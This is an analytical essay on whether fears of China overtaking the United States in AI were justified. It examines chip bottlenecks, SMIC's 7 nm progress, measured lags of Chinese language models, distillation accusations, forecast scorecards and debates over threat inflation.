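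That October, Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of China's national legislature. He said China was still following others in frontier theory and was well behind in basic research and technical platforms. He concluded from the sanctions on ZTE that China had to control the core technologies itself.

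Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, had already begun a series on technologies that China could not make for itself. The series ran to 35 articles between April and July 2018, starting with lithography machines. Others covered chips, operating systems, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, and industrial software such as chip-design tools. Much of the list, such as aircraft steel and bearings for tunnelling machines, had nothing to do with AI, but the chip items closely match the chokepoints that CSET later identified.

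In January 2022 a Peking University institute published a study of what would happen if China and the United States cut their technological ties. Its researchers compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace, and concluded that both would lose from decoupling and that China would probably lose more. The study disappeared from the institute's website within about a week.

All of these people had reasons to stress weakness. Tan belonged to an academy that would receive some of the money if legislators increased spending on basic research. Liu Yadong, the editor of Science and Technology Daily, was campaigning against boastful coverage of Chinese technology, and a list of failures supported his case. The scholars at Peking University may have wanted to discourage both governments from a confrontation. Even if their pessimism was sincere, it could have led them to choose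 the gloomiest figures.

But there were also incentives to exaggerate China's strength. Chinese officials like to report progress, and companies seeking state money have to promise it. The industry's best-known fraud exaggerated progress. In 2006 investigators found that a Shanghai professor's celebrated Hanxin chip was a fake. The withdrawal of the Peking University study also suggests that admitting weakness could be unwelcome in Beijing, though it doesn't prove the study's conclusions.

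Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence of dependence than experts' statements, because a company gains nothing by paying for foreign technology it doesn't need. According to Khan and colleagues, large Chinese businesses imported 95 percent of the central processors they used. Huawei had more reason than almost any other company to avoid foreign suppliers, but it still had TSMC make its AI chip. The Chinese experts were right about the gaps, whatever their motives. Most argued that China should spend more on trying to close them, and they did not claim that it never could.

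### The record of the chip fund

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan for it, and added a second round of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. Khan and Flynn put the government's plans for the whole chip industry at $150 billion over ten years. The later CSET estimate of $15 billion a year in subsidies is exactly a tenth of that, so it may be the plan's yearly average rather than a record of actual spending. Khan and Flynn put national-level subsidies at $18.8 billion by 2018, while TSMC alone was investing $34 billion in new fabs.

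SMIC received nearly $6 billion in subsidies between 2014 and 2018, equal to more than 40 percent of its revenue. TSMC, Samsung and Intel received similar amounts in dollars, but because they were much larger, their subsidies equaled between about 1 and 3 percent of revenue. China's subsidies were unusual mainly in how heavily its companies relied on them.

The fund put little money into the worst bottleneck, equipment and materials. They received only 8 percent of the first $12.7 billion it spent, about $1 billion, while fabs received 65 percent. Chinese fabs then spent much of their money on foreign machines, according to CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. By late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chip-making equipment. In the short run, the subsidies gave China more fabs but also made it more dependent on the countries that equipped them.

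The fund's results were uneven. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group whose businesses had received money from the fund, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In July 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators detained the fund's head, and they soon opened cases against several others connected with it. But the fund was also a major investor in SMIC and in Yangtze Memory, which by late 2022 was selling one of the world's most advanced flash memory chips. In 2024 the government raised a third round of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined.

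### SMIC reaches 7 nanometres

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a 7 nm chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. SMIC had therefore moved from its first 14 nm products to 7 nm in roughly two years, without an EUV machine.

It used older lithography machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. That light cannot print the finest lines in a single exposure, so the manufacturer splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure slows production and must line up almost perfectly with the one before, which leads to more faulty chips. TSMC had used this method for its own first 7 nm chips.

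The bitcoin chip did not by itself show that SMIC could supply AI developers. It was a good place to start because a bitcoin chip is small and repeats one simple circuit. AI chips are far larger, so each is much more likely to contain a fatal defect. If a process leaves an average of one fatal defect in every 2 square centimetres, and the defects fall at random, the share of chips with no defect is e^(−A/2), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres. That share is 90 percent for a bitcoin chip of 0.2 square centimetres and 5 percent for an AI chip of 6 square centimetres, although manufacturers can rescue some large chips by switching off the damaged parts.

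The discovery nonetheless seriously undermined the view that Chinese manufacturing would stay at 14 nm, but it did not refute the more careful CSET forecasts. Khan and Flynn had written that the ban on EUV machines would keep Chinese fabs from getting past 7 nm for the foreseeable future, which allowed for 7 nm itself. Khan had forecast that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade, but that effort had not taken place. SMIC could still buy lithography machines capable of 45 nm or below, which Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to stop selling to China.

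SMIC later went a little further than Khan and Flynn expected. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a process denser than its 7 nm one. The new process was still much less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process, which dates from 2020. The lack of EUV therefore did hold SMIC back, but less than the forecast implied.

### Chinese AI chips up to 2026

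After losing access to TSMC, Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips to SMIC, and by 2025 it was selling them in large numbers. Few Chinese AI companies had wanted to give up Nvidia's better chips and familiar software before the United States introduced export controls in October 2022. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes that the controls gave these companies a reason to consider domestic suppliers.

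Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which has 384 Ascend chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. CloudMatrix could do about 1.7 times as much computation but used about four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power can accept that trade-off more easily than CSET's cost comparisons suggest. But CloudMatrix also needs more than five times as many chips, which are hard to make when advanced fabs are scarce.

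Chinese companies kept buying American chips when they could. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that in early 2025 three of them ordered over 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls, for more than $16 billion. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Beijing began to discourage H20 purchases later that year, so any subsequent fall in orders is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers preferred.

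The gap between individual chips remains wide. IFP reports that Huawei does not plan to offer a chip comparable to Nvidia's H200, which started shipping in 2024, before late 2027. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts the performance per dollar of Nvidia's newer GB300 at about 37 times that of its 2016 P100. To catch up, Huawei has to improve faster than Nvidia, which can use TSMC's best process.

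The bottlenecks have changed too. In 2021 Khan and colleagues thought memory chip design was unlikely to remain a major obstacle for China, because memory is more standardised than logic and Chinese firms compete well on price. They did not foresee how much AI would come to depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply it in quantity, and Epoch AI now lists it with TSMC's fabs and ASML's machines as one of the main chokepoints. A Chinese fab that produced many more Ascend processors could still run short of memory for them.

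The number of Chinese AI chips is hard to determine. Epoch AI can use the production and sales figures in the annual report of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, but for Huawei it has to combine outside analysts' estimates. A forecast of when China will be able to supply itself with AI chips therefore starts from an uncertain figure for Huawei, its largest producer.

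## How far behind were China's best AI models?

Testing finished AI systems is a more direct way to compare two countries than counting chips, papers or researchers. Since 2020, the obvious systems to compare have been large language models, and China has never had the best one overall in that time. It was roughly two years behind in 2022, and most estimates of the gap in 2026 are between three and eight months.

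### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, an analyst takes the best Chinese model's score on a test, finds when an American model first reached that score, and counts the months between the two dates. If an American model scored 60 percent in January and a Chinese model matched it in September, China was eight months behind.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

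The lag measured on a single day can mislead, because it drops when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, scoring 146.8. No Chinese model did noticeably better than Alibaba's before the end of the year, so the measured lag grew by five months between July and December.

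Release dates also leave out the time a company has a model before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. A rival that matched o3 would be four months further behind if the lag were measured from the announcement.

### Catching up with GPT-3

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could write passable prose or answer questions after seeing a few examples.

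Huawei and the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen announced the first Chinese model of that size, PanGu-α, ten months later, in April 2021. It had 200 billion parameters, and they trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips. But they trained the full model on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. By the usual estimate of about six calculations per parameter per token, training PanGu-α took less than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3.

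A better candidate for the first Chinese model to equal GPT-3 is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu released in August 2022. It scored 44.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3. That puts China 26 months behind. The best American models had also improved a lot by then, and Google's PaLM had scored 69 percent in April 2022.

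The 26-month estimate may be somewhat too high because Chinese developers were building models mainly for Chinese users. An English test would largely miss the abilities of the Chinese-language model with 260 billion parameters that Baidu announced in December 2021, for example. Still, the gap is ten months when measured by model size and more than two years when measured by test scores.

### Wu Dao 2.0

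Wu Dao 2.0 attracted more attention abroad than any other Chinese model in these years, but its size was also the poorest guide to ability. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, announced it on 1 June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and worked with pictures as well as text. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying that Beijing-funded researchers had surpassed Google and OpenAI, and many articles treated the tenfold difference in size as a measure of ability.

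Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model. In GPT-3, every token passes through all 175 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or two of them. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, the token skips the other 62. Doubling the number of experts therefore nearly doubles the parameter count but adds little computation per token. Each expert is also trained on only a fraction of the training text.

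In January 2021 Google had described a model of this kind with 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3, and nobody thought it was nine times as good. The Beijing Academy said Wu Dao had matched or beaten the best published results on nine tests, which covered several tasks, some involving images. The academy did not publish a full technical paper that would have let outsiders compare the large model with GPT-3.

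The design itself was sound, and most leading Chinese developers now use it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but fewer active ones. It is also far more capable than GPT-3, so neither count is a useful measure of capability.

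### DeepSeek

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest in Epoch's series, which starts in 2023.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of an investment fund, released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent one, o1, the previous September and released the full version about a month before R1. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for the full o1. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight, so anyone could download and run the trained model. American technology shares then lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

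Part of the shock came from DeepSeek's statement that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the Nvidia chips. R1 was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a fifth of the computation that GPT-4 did, and R1 scores 139 on the index against GPT-4's 126.

How close R1 brought China to the leading models depends on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb puts V3 nearly ten months behind in December 2024, the widest gap in that series. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 other benchmarks, finds the smallest gap only a month later, with R1. A new method had suddenly become very useful, and DeepSeek had worked out how to use it within months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, however, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used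 R1 for economically valuable work, and that Chinese models became good enough for serious programming only in the summer of 2026.

### Two months or eight?

In 2026, estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind ranged from about two months to about eight. yaroslavvb's chart puts it 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on the chart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model in April and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. CAISI also calculated a gap of about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

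CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. These are some of the results:

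| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
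| **Overall ability** | **1,260** | **999** | **800** |

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. The two look almost equal on the mathematics and science questions, partly because both are near the top of the scale and have little room to differ.

CAISI, which is part of the American government, gave five fields equal weight. Of the nine tests listed for DeepSeek, only one covers hacking and only one covers abstract puzzles. DeepSeek did badly on both, so two tests may account for about two-fifths of the result. The hacking score is also an estimate from a subset of the tasks. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek picked its own.

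Others have found the same difference between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. In October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, which Willison (2026) noted with some surprise in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days later the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), released a new version that gave private questions or answers 60 percent of the weight. Kimi's score fell to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

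A model trained on the test questions, or on many similar ones, will score higher on public tests than on fresh ones. American developers can train their models this way too, but the results suggest that it inflates Chinese models' scores more. Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests with harder ones, so the drop from 55 to 46 is not a clean measure of this effect.

These problems make headlines about percentages nearly useless. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October. The 39-point Arena gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index is also under 3 percent. But a model that scores 90 percent on an exam makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that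 scores 96 percent, even though their scores are only 6 points apart.

### The newest models

Kimi K3 was received in July 2026 much as Wu Dao had been, though it was a much better model. The day after its launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a test of building web pages. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counted only 12 wins for K3 over Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks.

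A week after K3's launch, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and asked it to write working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get from them.

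Later estimates of the lag mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives the British testers' figures for hacking, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers the same field a few months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index.

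| Estimate | Chinese model or group | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| Clark, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
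| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

The lower estimates rely more on public tests, so a general lag of four to eight months is more believable than one of three months. Through most of 2025, the British testers had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking, which suggests that the gap has narrowed there too.

China is ahead in open-weight models. Raschka puts the lag of the best new American one, Amazon's Ergo, at 177 days, nearly twice Kimi's. Chinese models are also often cheap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

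The lag may grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months and points to export controls and an American crackdown on copying. According to EconoTimes, Zhipu's next model was due in November 2026 but may slip to 2027 because of a shortage of advanced computing power.

### How much was copying?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a standard technique that companies may use on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Within days of the R1 panic, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July Michael Kratsios,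 the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

The Decoder saw support for Kratsios in Kimi K3's poor hacking results. The inference is plausible because American companies block most requests to write attacks, so a model that learned by copying would have few good examples. But K3's results would look much the same if Moonshot had less computing power or had concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks test.

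There is good evidence that copying was not the whole explanation. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly. DeepSeek also published its method, which rewards a model when a computer confirms that its answer is correct. An experimental version trained without worked examples of reasoning improved its score on the mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent, and other laboratories soon reproduced the effect on smaller models. DeepSeek's underlying model could still have absorbed some ChatGPT answers from the web or elsewhere.

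Anthropic's own figures also fit badly with the idea that copying determines which companies do well. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax did not have the best models of the three. However, these figures cover only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than a million careless ones. Distillation probably shortened the lag, but nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

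A copied ability is as useful to a customer or an army as an original one, but whether it was copied matters more for forecasts. A company that relies on answers from a rival's model can follow closely, but it will struggle to overtake the rival and will fall further behind if the rival finds a way to cut off its access.

### Ding's reply: who uses it?

Ding came to think that a country's power depends less on having the best AI model than on how widely its businesses use AI. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) and a book the next year, he argued that technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity, make a country more powerful as they spread into ordinary businesses over decades, so a six-month lag at the frontier matters little. In his account, the United States overtook Britain this way around 1900 by training large numbers of mechanical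 engineers and putting machine tools into many factories, though it did not lead in science. The Soviet Union later did excellent science but spread the results poorly.

Ding thought China was weak at this kind of spread. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into those about inventing technology and those about spreading it. China's average rank was about 14th on the first group and 47th on the second. To gauge how widely each country could train AI engineers, he also counted the universities with researchers who published at leading AI conferences, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

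This contradicts Lee, who thought China's greatest strength was putting AI to use. Ding's evidence is broader than Lee's anecdotes about phone apps, but most of it concerns technology in general and dates from around 2020. It also has large exceptions, such as industrial robots. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than half of the world total and over eight times the American number.

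Estimates of AI use conflict. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. It relied largely on data from its own products and had to adjust for their being less common in China. China's official internet survey counted 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, or 43 percent of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. In an American survey from August 2025, 55 percent of adults under 65 had used generative AI. The Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners, so the gap may be smaller than these surveys suggest, but the United States was probably still ahead.

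All of these figures count asking a chatbot for a recipe as use. Ding's argument is about whether hospitals, factories and small firms become more productive, and no good comparison of that exists. The State Council evidently takes the question seriously, since its "AI Plus" policy aims for 70 percent penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Foreigners are also adopting Chinese models quickly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Foreign adoption brings Chinese developers income and influence, but the productivity gains go to the users.

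### Scoring the forecasts

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council: in step with the most advanced countries by 2020 | Missed in language models |
| July 2017 | State Council: some technologies and applications world-leading by 2025 | Met, for example in open-weight models |
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt: possibly level by about 2022 | Wrong; about two years behind in language models |
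| 2018 | Lee: China soon ahead, by implementing faster | Wrong for the best models; unproven for use |
| Feb 2020 | Schmidt: a rival with better research and computing in the 2030s, unless trends change | Open |
| 2020 | Khan: no state-of-the-art Chinese AI chips for at least a decade, if the allies act together | Open; right so far |
| Aug 2020 | Allison and Schmidt: China passes the United States soon after 2025 | Has not happened; months behind |
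| Mar 2021 | NSCAI: China could pass within a decade if trends do not change | Open |
| Oct 2021 | Chaillan: already over | Wrong |
| Sept 2022 | SCSP: small American lead, with 2025–2030 decisive | Right about the lead, if "small" covers two years; the rest is open |
| Nov 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is falling behind | Wrong |
| June 2026 | Trend line in Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*: open-weight models level on 3 December 2026 | Wrong; Raschka found a 93-day lag on that date |

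Dborin did not believe his own trend line, which came from one index on which the gap had shrunk since 2024. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. His objection also applies to several other rows, because a forecaster who picks the fastest-moving measure will nearly always predict that the gap will close early.

The forecast by Allison and Schmidt is the hardest to judge fairly. China has not passed the United States, but a lag of some months in 2026 is much nearer to their prediction than GLM-130B gave reason to expect in 2022. They also qualified the forecast with "on the current trajectory", and from October 2022 American export controls were slowing China's progress. Their defenders can argue that China would have passed the United States without the controls. Lee's forecast can't be defended in the same way,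 because he expected competent engineers and abundant data to be enough, and the largest advances after 2018 came from new methods and far more computing power.

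## Was the alarm threat inflation?

The boldest forecasts that China would overtake the United States in AI had failed by December 2026, but whether a claim was threat inflation depends on how people argued from the evidence they had at the time. Two widely repeated claims, the $70 billion figure and Nicolas Chaillan's statement that the race was over, were threat inflation. The claim that China's data gave it an advantage was partly true, but it became threat inflation when people applied it to AI in general. The NSCAI's conditional warning was not threat inflation, although some of the language around it was overheated.

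### Who made the charge?

Most critics did not use the term. They wrote of exaggeration, hysteria or a convenient story, and they had different targets.

*Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's book for Foreign Affairs in November 2018. The reviewers admired his account of Chinese companies but thought he had overestimated China's AI in his eagerness to correct people who underestimated it. Lee treated deep learning as a single breakthrough, already made. The reviewers replied that it had grown out of decades-old ideas through many smaller innovations, which were still coming, so laboratories doing basic research would keep an advantage over companies that only built products. They also pointed out that Tencent, WeChat's owner, had trouble combining data from its own departments. They feared that exaggerating China's strength would encourage an arms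 race in which armed forces used accident-prone weapons too early.

Their point about deep learning has held up well, but they were less careful with some of their evidence. They quoted Schmidt's 2017 timetable, in which China would be ahead by 2025, as his own warning, although he was paraphrasing the Chinese government. To show that Chinese state projects under-deliver, they wrote that a $150 billion chip fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. But $150 billion was roughly the government's plan for the whole chip industry. The fund had raised a little over $20 billion and had already invested more than half of it.

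Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, responded to a version of the alarm aimed at Europe. In September 2020, for example, an expert witness told a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that a technological third world war between China and the United States had already begun, while Europe philosophised about ethics. Bryson and Malikova also traced a slide an academic had shown to 20 Dutch ambassadors. The slide was titled as a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, but its "Chinese" group included every Asian company on the chart.

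Bryson and Malikova tested whether only two powers mattered. They listed the companies that had registered at least two international patents in one AI category in 2019, then added up the companies' patents and stock-market value by region. European companies had about as many patents as Chinese ones. On both measures, the rest of the world was well ahead of Europe and China combined, and the United States was well ahead of all the others combined. They concluded that people had exaggerated Chinese capacity.

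Bryson and Malikova acknowledged that both their measures were imperfect, but thought the measures should favour the supposed champions. That is doubtful for China. Chinese applicants filed very few of their AI patents abroad, and Huawei, one of the largest patent holders, is not listed and so has no stock-market value. The results are good evidence against a world divided between two AI powers, but weaker evidence about how good Chinese AI was.

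The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focused more on who benefited from the alarm. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes industry and national security figures using China to argue against antitrust and privacy laws and for public funding of AI. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute who had worked at Google, called the China argument "a really convenient narrative" in a passage reproduced in the institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*.

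Michael Swaine used the term "threat inflation" in a June 2022 paper for the Quincy Institute about China's armed forces in general. He argued that American assessments often relied on distorted evidence and worst-case assumptions. He thought this inflation diverted money from other needs, weakened moderates in China and made an avoidable war more likely. His paper gives reasons to expect that claims about Chinese AI were inflated too, but its evidence is about the military and cannot establish that any particular AI claim was inflated.

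Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the exaggeration but still wanted more military AI. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) told senators that exaggerated claims about AI and misunderstandings of other countries' progress were feeding mutual suspicion. He feared that both sides would rush unsafe systems into use, and he recommended talks with China. He also asked for a substantial increase in the Pentagon's AI funding.

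A later version of the charge concerns what China wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that American actors had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. It adds that some of them probably believed the story while others may have inflated the threat deliberately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the real race is between mostly American companies. Even if these arguments are right, they do not settle the older dispute about capability, because a country can become very good at AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

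### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

The best-known American precedent is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union tested its first successful intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. An American intelligence estimate of early 1960 projected 140 to 200 by mid-1961. In September 1961, analysts working from satellite photographs put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, that the gap had favoured the United States. By the time of the September estimate, Washington had begun or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time.

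Bird and Bird blame the mistaken estimates on Soviet secrecy and deception, poor intelligence and biased analysis, but they also call the estimates reasonable. President Eisenhower was less forgiving, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. He said in January 1961 that an earlier "bomber gap" had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being another.

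These scares had a Cold War precedent. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes a series of estimates between 1946 and 1952 that set out the worst attack the Soviet Union could make, usually 18 months to two years ahead. Each new estimate tended to push the date back, and none addressed how likely war was. Schmidt also pushed back his date for parity, although his dates were forecasts and not deliberate worst cases.

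The comparison between AI and the missile gap fails in several ways. Satellite photographs could settle the argument about missiles because missiles can be counted, but the main disagreement about China was over how much data and chips matter, which no photograph can show. Chinese AI was also much more open to inspection than Soviet missiles, because researchers published papers and companies entered public contests. The State Council listed China's weaknesses in its 2017 plan, whereas Khrushchev had encouraged the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States turned out to be far ahead in missiles, while China's best AI models are now within months of America's.

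Japan's Fifth Generation project is closer in subject. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing. The Pentagon's research agency responded with a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade. Japan spent roughly $400 million and produced working machines, but few people wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to do the same work.

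That episode is a good reason not to treat a government's plan as evidence of what it will achieve, as some readers did with China's 2017 plan. But Japan had bet on one technical approach in one state project. Chinese AI came mainly from many competing companies that used the same methods as their American rivals, so the failure of any one project would have mattered much less.

### Who gained from the alarm?

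Schmidt held Alphabet shares and invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the NSCAI, and several of his fellow commissioners were technology executives. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies like the commissioners' stood to gain from these changes. A study by the anthropologist Roberto González, covered by Common Dreams, found that the five largest military contracts with major technology firms between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. A ceiling is the most that an agency may order, so the firms may have received less.

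But the commissioners also wrote things that didn't suit their employers. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that they described the concentration of AI in a few large companies as a threat to American competitiveness. The commissioners also recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, which would reduce American manufacturers' sales. Their interests are a good reason to check their forecast against the evidence, but don't show whether it was wrong.

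Facebook's use of China as an argument against being broken up is easier to document. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as an answer to any question about splitting up Facebook. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar argument in 2019. In September 2021 an industry group whose members included Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple published a paper arguing that new antitrust bills posed national security dangers. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

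At the hearing Zuckerberg also said that requiring consent for face recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The argument plainly served Facebook's interests, but he was right that the Chinese companies were strong, since they took the top places in the NIST ranking that November. He gave no good evidence that consent rules would determine which country's companies led. The antitrust argument had a similar weakness, because it assumed that large companies innovate more when they are not broken up. China's regulators were meanwhile getting tougher with Alibaba and Tencent.

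Some contractors' claims had less evidence to support them. According to Transformer, which cites the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. CSET estimated that the two militaries spent about the same amount on AI in 2020, although Wang may have meant a later year or a different kind of spending.

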